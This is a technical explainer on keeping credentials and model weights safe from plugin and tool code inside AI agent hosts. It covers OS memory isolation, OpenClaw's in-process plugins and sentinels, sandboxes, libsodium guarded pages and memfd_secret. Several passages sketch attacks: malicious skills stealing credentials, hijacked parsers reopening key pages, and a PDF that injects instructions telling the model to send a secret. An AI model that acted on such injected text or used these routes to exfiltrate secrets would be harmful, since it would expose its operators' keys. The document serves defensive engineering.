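# Protecting secrets from tool code that runs inside an AI agent's process

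## What tool code can reach inside an agent's process

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A tool is software that performs an action, such as querying a database or converting a PDF to text, and many tools come from people other than the agent's developer. The agent host is the program that runs the loop between the model and the tools. It also holds secrets: API keys for paid or private services, signing keys that authorise payments or software releases, and sometimes the model's weights. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents of this kind as privileged runtimes in which every stage, from the prompt builder to the plugin loader, has the same rights on the machine as the whole program. A tool that the host loads into its own process gets those rights too. Whether the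 tool can read the secrets depends on where its code runs and on what separation the processor, the operating system or the language runtime enforces between that code and the secrets.

### Processes, pages and system calls

A process is a running program with its own address space, the range of memory addresses its instructions can use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) traces the isolation of processes to time-sharing computers, on which several programs had to share resources. It notes that isolation was first used for practical reasons and later became a security mechanism as well.

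The addresses a program uses are virtual. On each memory access, the processor splits the address into a page number and a position within that page, which is usually 4 KiB long. It looks up the page number in the process's page table, which the operating-system kernel maintains, to find the page's physical location and its read, write and execute permissions. If the table has no valid entry, or the permissions forbid the access, the processor interrupts the instruction and passes control to the kernel, which normally ends the program. Each process has its own page table, so the same address leads to different memory in different processes.

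Native code, meaning machine instructions that the processor runs directly, can try to read any address. Nearly all reads of memory mapped in its own process succeed, because the page table doesn't record which library an instruction came from. A JPEG decoder therefore has the same access to memory as the payment-signing function in the same process.

A host could mark the page that holds a key as inaccessible and open it only when it needs the key. Three properties of the hardware and the kernel limit this. A 32-byte signing key fills less than 1% of a page, and unless the programmer arranges otherwise the rest of the page holds unrelated objects that other code needs. Permissions also apply to the whole process. A thread, one of the sequences of instructions that a process runs concurrently, has its own registers and stack but shares the page table with every other thread, so a page that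 one thread opens for a signature is open to a parser on another thread for as long as the signature takes. (Protection keys, which the system ERIM uses, give each thread separate rights.)

Native code that is denied access to a page can still request that the kernel change the page's permissions. Only the kernel edits the page table, but it does so at the request of the process, through a system call, and it does not normally check which library made the request. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) reviews 211 research works and 61 deployed programs that divide software into parts with separate rights. It identifies system calls and other kernel interfaces as among the major weak spots of such divisions.

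### An agent host and its document parser

For example, an agent host might process invoices on a company's server under a single user account. It sends each PDF to a third-party parser, gives the extracted text to a model, and signs a payment instruction if the invoice is in order. The parser, a C library, needs only the document's bytes and somewhere to put the text.

The host holds three secrets. The first is an API key for a cloud service, which the host receives in its environment, a list of named strings that a process gets when it starts. The second is a 32-byte signing key, which the host reads from a file that only its user account may read and loads into the heap, the region of memory where a program allocates its objects. The third is 16 GiB of model weights, which the host reads from disk and copies into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU).

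Once the host has made its first request, the API key exists in the environment, in a configuration object on the heap, and probably in the buffer that held the request's headers. A defence has to hide every copy. The weights are hard to hide because of their size. In ordinary memory they would fill 4,194,304 pages of 4 KiB, so a host that hid and revealed them by editing the page table would have to change millions of entries each time, or 8,192 if it used 2 MiB pages.

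### Three kinds of opponent

The parser may threaten these secrets in three ways, and a defence that is adequate against one can be worthless against another.

A *buggy library* can read past the end of a buffer. For example, if a PDF overstates the length of an embedded object and the parser uses that length without checking it, the parser also copies neighbouring heap memory. This doesn't require anyone to take control of the program, and may even happen by accident. The read covers only memory near the buffer and ends at the first page the process has no permission to read. The extra bytes become part of the extracted text, which goes into the model's context, the logs, and the provider's servers if the model runs remotely. Error messages can leak data the same way. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude custom tools*, the guide to writing tools for its Agent SDK, the model receives the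 raw exception message when a tool doesn't catch an exception. Any credential in that message would reach the model too.

Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL cryptography library, exposed up to 64 KiB of neighbouring memory per request. The bug was in the same library that handled the keys, so a boundary around the library would have enclosed both. Lefeuvre and colleagues give Heartbleed as a case that may require a boundary finer than a whole library.

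A *hijacked library* is harmless until malicious input lets an attacker take control of it. For example, a crafted PDF can make the parser overwrite a function pointer or a return address, so that execution continues where the attacker chose. From then on the attacker can read any mapped address and make any system call that the host could make. Attackers can also take control without corrupting memory. Zhang and colleagues point to loaders that unpickle a downloaded payload, which means they rebuild Python objects from a data format that can trigger code. Because the library behaves properly until the malicious input arrives, the host can restrict it beforehand, and those restrictions stay in force provided that the attacker cannot get the kernel to lift them.

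With a *malicious library*, the defender has no such interval. The library author's code runs when the host loads it, before the first document, and can replace functions, start threads or wait for the signing key to appear, all without exploiting a bug. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign, which planted hundreds of malicious skills (packages of instructions and scripts for agents) on the marketplace ClawHub. They posed as wallet, trading and productivity tools, and their payloads could take browser data, SSH credentials, keychains and documents. Most of that data is stored in files, so even perfect protection of the agent's memory would have left it exposed.

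The same PDF can also attack the model rather than the parser, with text that instructs the model to send a secret somewhere. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a tool for confining agent code on Linux, treats this attack, called prompt injection, separately from untrusted code. The separation makes sense because the parser may work exactly as intended, and the harm comes from a legitimate tool that the model then calls. A memory boundary around the parser therefore doesn't prevent prompt injection.

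### Inside the process, in a child process, on a remote server

Current agent software lets a tool run in any of the three places. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and Anthropic's *Connect to external tools with MCP* lists servers that run inside the application, servers that run as local processes, and servers that the agent reaches over HTTP. Developers often choose one for convenience. The Mintlify page *custom tools*, a guide to the same SDK, recommends running tools in-process because this avoids the overhead of communicating between processes and gives tools direct access to the application's variables and state. That access is useful when the developer wrote the tool, but it also exposes any secrets in those variables to code the developer did not write, such as the invoice parser.

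The SDK's own controls do not change this. A list of allowed tools determines which calls the model may make without asking permission, but does not affect what a tool's code does once it runs. Tools can also have annotations, such as a read-only hint, but Anthropic warns that these are metadata and that a tool marked read-only can still write to disk.

In the second arrangement, the host starts the parser as a child process with its own page table, so an over-read returns only the parser's own memory. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, the client launches a local server as a subprocess and exchanges JSON messages with it over standard input and output. The July 2026 revision keeps this transport alongside HTTP (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026).

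Running the parser in a child process protects less than it seems to if the parser is hijacked or malicious. The child normally runs under the same user account as the host and can open the same files, including the signing key and the weights. It inherits a copy of the host's environment unless the host passes a reduced one. On Linux it can usually read the host's starting environment anyway, because the kernel presents it as a file to other processes of the same user. It may also be able to read the host's memory through the kernel's debugging interface, although many distributions restrict that interface to a process's own descendants, which stops a child from inspecting its parent. The system call fork gives the child a copy of the parent's address space, so a parser that runs in a forked child without loading a fresh program starts with both keys in its memory.

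The security policy of the Model Context Protocol notes that client and server may run with equivalent privilege, and it classes attacks between them as intentional behaviour, not vulnerabilities. A child process is a strong boundary only when the host restricts it. *SPA* (2026), a research system that controls how information flows through an agent, lets each tool run either in the agent's process or in a short-lived container with an unprivileged user, a read-only filesystem, no network access and a time limit. Without network access, a tool that reads a secret in the container can pass it on only through its reply.

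A parser on a remote server has no access to the host's machine. It receives only the document and whatever credential the host attaches to the request. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the ChatGPT plugins OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024 worked this way, with no plugin code on the user's machine. But every invoice goes to the parser's operator, which for many companies would be a worse disclosure than the one they set out to prevent.

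The table assumes a parser under an attacker's control, written in native code, with no restrictions beyond those of the user account.

| Where the secret lies | Parser inside the host process | Parser in a child process | Parser on a remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap (both keys) | Reads it directly | No direct access; a forked child may start with a copy | No access |
| Environment (API key) | Reads it directly | Inherits a copy by default | Receives only what the host sends |
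| Files (signing key, weights) | Opens them with the host's rights | Opens them with the same rights | No access |
| GPU memory (weights) | Can have the GPU driver copy them out | No access to the host's GPU session, but the weights file is open to it | No access |

Tool authors can't always choose where their code runs. Li and colleagues use the example of a skill package, similar to the invoice parser, that extracts text from PDFs with a bundled Python script. They observe that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with full local privileges under the coding tool Claude Code, which has since added isolation modes. In OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines, plugins run inside the central gateway process.

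All three places share a risk because the parser's reply enters the model's context. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found no deliberate separation between the outputs of different tools in the agents it studied. A remote parser cannot read the signing key, but it can return text containing instructions for the model to use the key.

### Shielding a secret and confining code

A host that keeps the parser in its own process can draw a boundary around the secret or around the parser. Lefeuvre and colleagues use the term *safebox* for a boundary that prevents the rest of the program from accessing trusted code and its data. A *sandbox* prevents an untrusted component from accessing anything except what it needs. When two components each lose access to the other, they call this *mutual distrust*. The parts separated by these boundaries are called compartments.

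In the invoice example, a safebox would hold the signing key and the signing function. The parser could not read the key, and neither could an image decoder, a logging library or a plugin added later, so nobody would have to know in advance which component will fail. But the parser would keep its access to the rest of the host. An attacker who hijacked the parser could change the payee's account number in the agent loop's memory just before the host requested a signature, and the signing function would validly sign a false payment. The signing function would then be a confused deputy, a component that has more rights than its caller and uses them on the caller's behalf.

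A sandbox around the parser would prevent that tampering and protect all three secrets, but the image decoder would still need its own sandbox. The host must also validate the parser's output, since a false length in the reply could make the host read past the end of the data.

A boundary can enforce three properties. Confidentiality means that code cannot read outside its compartment, integrity means that it cannot write outside it, and availability means that it cannot stop other compartments from running. Lefeuvre and colleagues treat integrity as the prerequisite for the other two, so protecting a secret takes integrity as well as confidentiality. A parser that can overwrite the host's function pointers can make the host's own code read the key and copy it out, without reading the key itself.

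Sandboxes are the most common approach in practice. Of the classes of deployed software in the review, only the chat program Irssi follows a plain safebox model. Researchers have advocated isolating cryptographic keys for decades, but the review found no viable adoption by the leading cryptography libraries. Fewer than 56 of the 1,520 widely installed Debian packages that the review screened had any kind of division. A developer who adds a parser to an agent should therefore assume that the parser can read everything in the process, unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

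### Plugins that share the agent's interpreter

Many agent hosts are Python or JavaScript programs, and their plugins are often written in the same language. An interpreter, which is a native program, then runs both, so the plugin has no machine instructions of its own for the processor to check.

Suppose the invoice parser is a Python package that evaluates an expression naming the host's configuration object. The interpreter finds the object, follows the pointer to the API key and loads the string. When the agent's own code reads the key, the interpreter uses the same instructions to perform the same loads, often on the same thread. Page-table permissions therefore can't block the parser's read while allowing the agent's.

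The host can't simply block access to the key's memory page before each call to the plugin and restore it afterwards, because the interpreter puts the agent's and the plugin's objects on the same pages. The standard Python interpreter also stores a reference count inside most objects, so even passing an object around writes to its page. To separate the two by page, a developer would have to rebuild the interpreter's memory allocator and mark every switch between agent code and plugin code.

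A parser written in pure Python rarely reads past the end of a buffer, because the interpreter checks the bounds of each access, but many Python packages wrap a C library, which brings the risk back. A malicious plugin has an easier task in Python than in native code. It can read the environment variables with one line, get a list of container objects from the garbage collector and search them for keys, and read raw memory through Python's standard module for calling C functions.

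JavaScript developers faced this problem in the browser long before agents existed. *Transaction-based Sandboxing for JavaScript* (2016) explains that every script on a page has the same authority and can read and change any value reachable from the global object. Keeping a key in a local variable that can't be reached from the global object helps against careless scripts, but a hostile script can replace a shared function, such as the one that sends web requests, and collect the key when the page's own code passes it in.

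One remedy is to restrict the language features that the plugin's code may use. *The Essence of JavaScript* (2015) discusses ADsafe, Caja and Facebook JavaScript, which are reduced versions of JavaScript that forbid dangerous features, such as executing text as code, and add checks at run time. It is hard to show that such a subset closes every path to a forbidden object, and the paper builds a formal model of JavaScript to test claims of this kind.

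The alternative is to stop sharing the interpreter. *IFC Inside* (2015) runs several instances of the JavaScript virtual machine in separate operating-system threads, so a script in one cannot refer to an object in another. The isolation then depends on what the platform lets scripts do. Plain JavaScript has no functions for input or output, but a server platform such as Node.js adds access to the file system, and a plugin with that access could open the signing key's file from its own virtual machine. The virtual machines also share one page table, so an attacker who exploits a memory bug in a virtual machine to run native code in the host's process can read both keys.

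## OpenClaw: plugins that run inside the gateway process

OpenClaw is an open-source agent used through chat services such as Discord and Telegram. Its gateway is the central process, which runs continuously and hosts both the agent and its plugins. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the gateway owns the connections to the chat services, the configuration, the credentials and the interface operators use to control the system. By default it accepts network connections only from the machine it runs on.

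### How a plugin gets into the gateway

Each plugin has a manifest, a file that describes the plugin and its settings. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, the gateway first searches the configured folders for manifests, which it can check without running any plugin code. It then decides which plugins to enable. It loads each enabled JavaScript plugin with `require`, the ordinary Node.js function for loading a module, and calls the plugin's `register` function, which adds the plugin's features to a central registry where the rest of the gateway finds them. In some cases the gateway runs a plugin's entry code earlier, just to learn what the plugin offers.

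If the invoice parser were an OpenClaw plugin, it could open files, make network connections and start other programs under the gateway's user account. It would also run in the same interpreter as the code that handles the API keys.

OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* tells operators that plugins run in-process and to "treat them as trusted code". A March 2026 advisory applies the same principle to `runtime.system.runCommandWithTimeout`, a function that lets plugins run operating-system commands. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) classifies the issue as command injection, with a medium severity of 5.3 out of 10, and lists 2026.2.19 as the fixed version. But the advisory itself describes a clarification of the trust boundary, and places command execution by plugins inside it. The advisory text reproduced in Vulners' *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin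 boundary* explains that plugins already have the same operating-system privileges as OpenClaw. A plugin that couldn't use this function could start a program through Node.js instead. Upgrading therefore doesn't separate plugins from the gateway, and the current documentation still describes them as in-process.

### From SecretRef to outgoing request

An operator can write an API key directly into OpenClaw's configuration file or use a SecretRef, an object that records where the key is kept. A SecretRef's three fields are the kind of source, the name of a configured provider and an identifier. *Secrets management*, an older OpenClaw guide, covers three kinds of source: an environment variable, a file, and a program that fetches the secret, for instance from a password manager. The current version adds a secret store that belongs to the gateway.

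Suppose the key for the invoice agent's model provider is in HashiCorp Vault, a secrets server. When the gateway starts, it runs the configured Vault program without a shell and reads the key from the program's output. It does this for every SecretRef in active use and stores the results as a snapshot in its own memory. Later requests read only the snapshot, so a Vault outage doesn't interrupt a running agent. When the operator reloads the secrets, the gateway replaces the whole snapshot in one step.

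The current documentation describes a step that isn't in the older guide. For model-provider keys that come from SecretRefs, the gateway creates a sentinel, an encrypted placeholder that only the same process can turn back into the key. The sentinel then takes the key's place in most of the model call's handling, including logs and error objects. Just before the request leaves the process, a wrapper around the network function replaces the sentinel in the URL or headers with the real key. The wrapper blocks any request containing a sentinel it doesn't recognise. Some providers' client libraries don't accept a custom network function, so for those the gateway has to restore the key earlier, when it creates the client.

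This protects against disclosure through files and logs. If someone tricks the model into reading the configuration file, the model finds a reference to Vault, and an error message that includes the request settings shows a sentinel. The protection covers only credentials the operator has migrated. Old copies can remain in `.env` files, databases and backups, and OpenClaw's audit command looks for some of them.

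None of these steps stops a plugin from reading the key. OpenClaw's *Runtime model* states that sentinels "are not process isolation" and that the real value stays in the memory of the same process. A malicious plugin could replace the network function underneath the wrapper and read the headers after substitution, or ask Node.js for a heap dump, which contains the program's strings. It could also run the Vault program itself with the gateway's access token. Chat credentials are no safer, because the sentinel mechanism covers model providers, while the code that sends Discord and Telegram messages reads the snapshot directly.

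### Controls at installation

OpenClaw defends against bad plugins mainly by helping the operator avoid installing them. The operator can list the permitted plugins in `plugins.allow`. OpenClaw treats its own catalogue and ClawHub as trusted sources. For a new source elsewhere, such as an npm package, a git repository or a local folder, the installer shows a warning first. An unattended installation from such a source fails unless the operator passes `--force`.

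An operator who wants a stricter check can set `security.installPolicy` to their own program. OpenClaw runs this program after fetching the plugin's files and before completing the installation, and the program returns allow, warn or block. After a warning, a person at the terminal has to type the plugin's name to continue. The `--force` option doesn't override the policy, and if the policy program fails, the installation stops. OpenClaw has no built-in check that blocks dangerous code during installation, although a separate audit command scans for it.

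These controls all allow or block a plugin before it starts. Once allowed, every plugin has the same access to memory, however closely the operator inspected it. The decision can also rest on weak evidence. ClawHub counts as a trusted source, but the ClawHavoc campaign planted its malicious skills there. Updates reuse the source that the operator chose at installation, so a harmful new version from a familiar publisher would probably arrive without a new source warning. Pinning an exact version, as OpenClaw recommends, prevents unexpected updates but also delays security fixes.

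### Code that runs outside the gateway

OpenClaw can keep other kinds of tool code away from the gateway's memory. Its shell tool, `exec`, runs commands as separate processes, by default on the gateway's machine and without asking for approval. Sandboxing is off by default, but the operator can enable it for these commands. The standard Docker and Podman profile runs the sandbox as an unprivileged user, with no network access and a read-only root filesystem. The sandbox also can't access the agent's workspace unless the operator shares it.

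The sandbox doesn't enclose plugins, because their code runs in the gateway process. An operator can put the whole gateway in a container, which limits the damage a plugin can do to the rest of the machine. But the gateway's credentials are in the container too, so the plugin can still read them.

For commands that run on the gateway's machine, OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* offers another option, also off by default. The command receives a sentinel in its environment instead of the key and sends its web requests through a local proxy, which substitutes the real key only in requests to hosts the operator has named for that key. If the command bypasses the proxy, it can send only the sentinel. A sentinel protects the key better here than it does against a plugin, because the means of decrypting it are in another process. However, the command can still use the key for any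 request that a permitted host accepts, and a host that repeats the key in its reply would disclose it. The proxy also works only for web requests, so it can't help a command that needs the invoice agent's signing key to sign a payment locally.

Cloud workers separate the code from the credentials most fully. A worker is a disposable machine that does the coding work for one session. For each assignment, the gateway issues the worker a credential for calling back to it, which expires after ten minutes. Under OpenClaw's *Cloud worker security model*, the worker can call only a fixed list of methods, which excludes the operator's controls. By default, the gateway forwards the worker's model requests, so the worker never has the provider's key. The worker's commands can't read the gateway's secret store either, and plugins don't start on the worker unless the session's toolset includes them.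 An attacker who takes over the worker can still read the session's files and make model requests for as long as the gateway accepts the worker's calls.

| Tool code | Where it runs | Credentials within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin | Gateway process | Every credential the gateway has resolved |
| Command, default settings | Child process on the gateway's machine | Values the operator marks as agent-readable, and files open to the gateway's account |
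| Command in a Docker or Podman sandbox | Container without network access | None from the shared store; only what the operator mounts or passes in |
| Cloud worker | Throwaway remote machine | A ten-minute credential for limited calls to the gateway |

### Bugs in the gateway's own code

Even if no plugin were malicious, the credentials would still depend on the gateway's own code. Zhang and colleagues audited that code with ClawAudit, a set of rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two static analysers that search source code for dangerous patterns without running it. They started from all 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They excluded 130 because they couldn't recover the commit that fixed the problem, and another 26 because they involved no JavaScript or TypeScript that the tools could scan. Of the remaining 446, 12 were critical and 134 high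 in severity. The largest class was authorisation bypass (77 cases), followed by path traversal (31), in which a crafted file name leads outside the intended folder, and command injection (30).

The researchers wrote 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries from the 229 advisories published before April, and tested them on the 217 later ones. Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later advisories with its standard rules and 66.8% with the new rules added. CodeQL's detection rate rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. An advisory counted as detected if the tool flagged anything in a file that the fix had changed, so some of these detections may have been for unrelated code. On the live repository of 16,433 files, the two tools produced more than 7,000 findings, and only 6 of the 50 the researchers checked by hand were real examples of the flagged pattern.

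The count of 602 reflects how closely people were looking as well as how many bugs there were, and the study doesn't compare OpenClaw with any other agent. These bugs matter for secrets because every component runs with the gateway's full rights, so a fault in one can expose the credentials that another uses. Rules of this kind detect missing checks in code that ought to have them, so they can't show how much access a plugin, honest or dishonest, has by design. However, one of the six real findings came from a rule for sandbox modes that are off by default, which OpenClaw documents as a deliberate choice.

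### SmythOS and AIOS

Other agent runtimes use the same arrangement but describe it in terms borrowed from operating systems. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) examines several of them. The open-source SmythOS runtime is a Node.js library that starts 16 services, including storage and a vault for secrets, inside the application's process. It gives each agent an identity and checks that identity's rights on each call to a service. However, any code that obtains the underlying storage or vault object can call it directly and bypass the check. SmythOS does run user-supplied code in a restricted form of JavaScript, which should make these objects harder to reach.

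The AIOS "kernel" is a Python web server that agents are supposed to use through functions modelled on system calls. Agents that a developer submits to the server run as threads in its process and share its Python objects, so they can bypass those functions. An agent that connects from elsewhere has a separate address space, but the server doesn't authenticate its requests.

Zou and colleagues propose a rival system, and their ratings come from their reading of public code and documentation as of May 2026. The point about shared memory doesn't depend on the ratings, since it follows from where the code runs. They concede that their own design fails if an agent keeps credentials or network routes outside the interfaces the design controls.

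### Whether to trust plugins

OpenClaw's developers describe the default installation as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. That operator chooses the plugins and owns the credentials, so no other customer's secrets are at risk. Running plugins in-process also makes OpenClaw simpler to extend, because plugins don't need a protocol between processes. A plugin can register any of 15 kinds of capability, from speech to web search, and one module can cover everything a vendor offers. A plugin that connects to a model provider through its own network code needs the real API key, so it could still read that key if it ran in a separate process.

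That argument applies to the provider's plugin reading the provider's key. It isn't a reason to let the same plugin read the Discord token, or to let a PDF parser read either secret. An operator may also be running code by dozens of authors, since a plugin from npm brings its own dependencies, and few people will inspect them all. Even if every author is honest, an attacker who hijacks a plugin inherits the trust that the operator gave to its author.

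An operator can therefore reserve plugins for integrations that need the gateway's credentials and run the invoice parser as a sandboxed command. The operator would have to set up the sandbox, which is off by default, and the parser would need a copy of each PDF inside it. The operator can use `openclaw sandbox explain` to check where tool commands will run.

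## Guarded memory pages for keys, and Linux memfd_secret

A host that runs the invoice parser in its own process can still keep the signing key unreadable except while it signs. It puts the key on a separate memory page and uses `mprotect`, the system call that changes page permissions, to block access to the page between signatures. This works on ordinary processors, and some cryptography libraries provide functions for it.

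### One signing key in a guarded allocation

*Secure memory*, a page in the documentation for the open-source cryptography library libsodium, describes functions for allocating guarded memory. When the host calls `sodium_malloc` for a 32-byte key, libsodium reserves whole pages and places the key in the last 32 bytes of one of them. The next page is a guard page with no permissions, so any access to it ends the program. Where the platform allows, libsodium puts another guard page in front. It also writes a known value, called a canary, just before the key and checks it later to detect overwriting. This takes three or four extra pages of address space, or up to 16 KiB for a 32-byte key.

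libsodium then calls `mlock`, which makes the kernel keep the page in memory and not write it to the swap area on disk. If this fails, for instance because the process has reached its limit on locked memory, `sodium_malloc` returns the memory anyway. A host that depends on locking has to call `sodium_mlock` itself and check the result. On systems that support it, libsodium also excludes the page from core dumps, the files in which the kernel saves a crashed program's memory.

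The host reads the key from its file straight into the allocation and calls `sodium_mprotect_noaccess`. From then on, the processor blocks every ordinary read of the page, including the host's own. For each payment, the host calls `sodium_mprotect_readonly`, computes the signature and makes the page inaccessible again. When it no longer needs the key, it calls `sodium_free`, which checks the canary, fills the region with zeros, unlocks it and releases it. libsodium has its own zeroing function because a compiler may delete an ordinary `memset` if the program never reads the zeroed memory.

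OpenSSL has a simpler facility, the secure heap, a single region that holds all of a program's secure allocations. Its manual warns that the guarantees depend on the operating system and advises developers to review the code. The table describes what that code does on Linux.

| Step | libsodium | OpenSSL secure heap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pages | For each allocation | For the heap as a whole |
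| Guard pages | After each allocation, and before it where the platform allows | At the two ends of the heap |
| Locking against swapping | Attempts it and continues silently if it fails | Attempts it and returns a warning value if it fails |
| Exclusion from core dumps | Where the system supports it | Where the system supports it |
| Closing the page between signatures | `sodium_mprotect_noaccess` | No function for this |
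| Erasure | Zeros the region on release | Zeros the region on release |

A key in the secure heap therefore stays readable from the moment the host loads it. The host also has to create the heap first by calling `CRYPTO_secure_malloc_init`. If it doesn't, the secure allocation functions return ordinary memory without an error. A single lock covers the heap, so threads that allocate or free secure memory wait for one another.

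### The over-read in Heartbleed

Heartbleed is the kind of accident these measures prevent. In TLS, the protocol for encrypted connections, one side can check that the connection is alive by sending a short heartbeat message, which the other side returns. The message contains some data and a number giving the data's length. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL copied that many bytes into the reply without checking the number against the size of the message received. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent far more, and receive whatever came next in the heap. The server kept running, so the attacker could repeat the request. Park, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *libmpk*, cite Heartbleed as a flaw that let attackers steal private keys and passwords.

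Such a copy reads consecutive addresses, starting from the message. A guarded allocation usually lies well away from the ordinary heap, so the copy would normally end before it reached the signing key. If the allocation were next to the heap, the copy would hit the guard page in front of the key and the program would crash, stopping the agent before the key could be read. The same applies to the invoice parser when a PDF overstates the length of an embedded object.

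The rest of the heap stays exposed, so an over-read can still return the API key from a request buffer, or text from an earlier invoice. Guard pages also stop only reads that run into them. If a bug gives the parser a completely wrong address, the read can land directly on the key. libsodium's closed page blocks that read, but OpenSSL's secure heap does not, because it stays readable.

### How hijacked code opens the page

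An attacker who controls the parser can undo the protection in a few steps. The host must keep a pointer to the key, and Linux lists the process's memory regions in a file that the process can read. With the address, the attacker calls `mprotect` to make the page readable and copies the 32 bytes. The kernel grants this call just as it would grant the same call from the host. A filter that blocked `mprotect` for the whole process would stop this, but it would also prevent the host from making the page readable when it needs to sign.

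The attacker can also read the key from another thread while the host has the page open to sign. If a signature takes 50 microseconds and the host signs ten times a second, the page is open 0.05% of the time. An accidental read is unlikely to fall in that interval, but a deliberate attacker gets ten chances every second. Reading the page directly while it is closed would normally crash the program, but the attacker can avoid that by passing the address to a system call such as `write`, which returns an error if the page is closed and copies the key if it is open.

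Because threads share page permissions, the host can also crash without an attack. If two threads sign at once, the first to finish closes the page while the second is still reading it. The host must either count the threads using the key or allow only one signature at a time.

A malicious parser doesn't need to open the page, because before the host loads the key, the parser can replace the function that reads the key file. Either attacker can still get the host to sign a false payment. Guarded pages therefore defend against the buggy library but only slightly hinder the other two attackers.

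### Copies outside the guarded page

Even against accidents, the guarded page protects only one copy of the key. To use the key, the processor loads it into registers, and when a function needs more registers than the processor has, the function stores some values on the stack. Those values stay there after the function returns, until another call overwrites them. The kernel also saves a thread's registers in its own memory when it switches to another thread.

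OpenSSL keeps the large integers of a private key in the secure heap, but its manual says that intermediate values may not be there. Some intermediate values are as useful to an attacker as the key. For an RSA key, either secret prime factor is enough to reconstruct the rest of the key.

In 2020, Linux developers discussed getting around this by loading a key from protected memory directly into the processor's vector registers and encrypting there. Andy Lutomirski objected that the kernel would still save those registers when switching between threads. Weimer (2020), in *[RFC PATCH] mm* thought the main problem was that programmers had no well-established way to write such code.

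Hosts written in JavaScript have less control over copies. The documentation for a Node.js version of libsodium, sodium-friends' *Memory Protection*, warns that many JavaScript buffer methods may break the guarantees of the guarded memory. For example, converting a buffer to a string makes a copy in the interpreter's heap that the program cannot reliably erase. This makes the API key hard to protect, because the host has to insert it in the headers of each request. A signing key can stay in its guarded page because only the signature has to leave.

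A guard page works by crashing the program, which can cause the kernel to write a core dump, another copy of the program's memory. libsodium keeps its guarded pages out of the dump, but the dump still contains the registers, the stacks and the ordinary heap. The libsodium documentation therefore recommends disabling core dumps except during development, and disabling kernel crash dumps on systems that have them. It also recommends disabling swap or, failing that, encrypting it.

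A forked child inherits the guarded page and can reopen it with `mprotect`. Erasing the key in the parent doesn't erase it in the child, because the two processes share the physical page only until one of them writes to it. When the parent overwrites the key with zeros, the kernel gives the parent a new page, and the child keeps the old one, which still holds the key. The child doesn't inherit the memory lock, so the kernel may later write the child's copy to swap. The host can avoid these problems by starting its children before it loads the key, or by marking the page with `MADV_DONTFORK`, a Linux setting that leaves it out of forked children.

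### The cost of `mprotect`

Park and colleagues measured 1,094 processor cycles for an `mprotect` call on one 4 KiB page, using a 2.4 GHz Intel Xeon server running Linux 4.14. That is about 0.46 microseconds, so opening and closing the page for a signature takes a little under a microsecond. The time rises with the number of pages, and it rises faster when they are scattered, because each then needs its own call. Changing a thread's rights with protection keys took about 23 cycles, regardless of the number of pages.

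On a host with many threads, clearing old page-table entries from other processor cores can take far longer than the call itself. Each core caches recently used entries in a small translation lookaside buffer (TLB). After the host closes the key's page, an old entry in another core's TLB could still let a thread there read the key. The kernel doesn't track which cores hold the entry, so it interrupts every other core that is running a thread of the process and waits for them all to discard it. *numaPTE* (Gao, Kang and colleagues, 2024) puts the delay at several microseconds, or even tens of microseconds on large machines.

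The researchers tested the effect on a server with eight processor sockets. One thread repeatedly changed a single permission bit on one 4 KiB page, while other threads ran in loops that shared no data with it. With threads running on the other sockets, `mprotect` became up to 40 times slower on Linux 4.17 and up to 15.5 times slower on Linux 6.5.7. The smaller figure for 6.5.7 is misleading, because even without the other threads, `mprotect` was about three times slower there than on 4.17. Threads on the same socket as the caller caused much less delay than threads on other sockets.

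An eight-socket server is an extreme case, and even there the overhead would barely affect an invoice agent. If each call took 20 microseconds, ten signatures a second would use 0.04% of one core's time and briefly interrupt the other cores. A server that signed 10,000 requests a second would use 40% of a core to change permissions.

### memfd_secret

`mprotect` changes the process's own page table, but on 64-bit systems the kernel can also reach the same memory through its direct map, a range of kernel addresses that covers all physical memory. *Keeping secrets in memfd areas* (Corbet, 2020) explains that an attacker with even a limited ability to run code in the kernel may be able to read any program's memory through this map. The Linux system call `memfd_secret` removes chosen pages from the map. When kernel developer Mike Rapoport first proposed the feature, he suggested small secrets,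 such as those in OpenSSL's allocator, as one of its first uses, and also mentioned the memory of virtual machines (Rapoport (2020), in *[RFC PATCH] mm*).

The host calls `memfd_secret` and receives a descriptor for a file that exists only in memory. The host then sets the file's size and maps the file into its address space. When the host first touches a page there, the kernel allocates it and removes it from the direct map. According to Arch Linux's *memfd_secret(2)* manual page, only processes that hold the descriptor have the page in their page tables. The kernel never writes the page to swap, and it blocks hibernation, which would save memory to disk, while any such file exists.

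The kernel also refuses many requests to read these pages on a program's behalf. Its `get_user_pages` functions, which find the physical memory behind a process's address, return an error for secret pages. The debugging interface depends on these functions to read another process's memory, so it can't read secret pages either. Rapoport, in the message that accompanied the original code (*mm*), adds that an attacker who exploits a kernel bug would have to rebuild the missing mapping before reading the key. He estimates that this takes at least three gadgets, which are fragments of existing code that an attacker chains together.

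According to Rapoport's message, the kernel can still reach this memory through the routines that copy data to and from the process making a system call. An ordinary `write` uses these routines, so a hijacked parser inside the host could send the key to a network connection with one call. The manual page makes the broader, less precise claim that a program cannot pass pointers to this memory to system calls.

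The parser shares the host's page table, so it can read the key from the secret page like any other memory, without a system call, unless the host blocks access with `mprotect`. `memfd_secret` is more useful when the parser runs in a child process under the same user account, because it stops the child from reading the key directly through the debugging interface. Even then, a process with permission to debug the host can take control of it and make it read out the key. The manual page mentions debugging as a route still open to an attacker who has already compromised the kernel.

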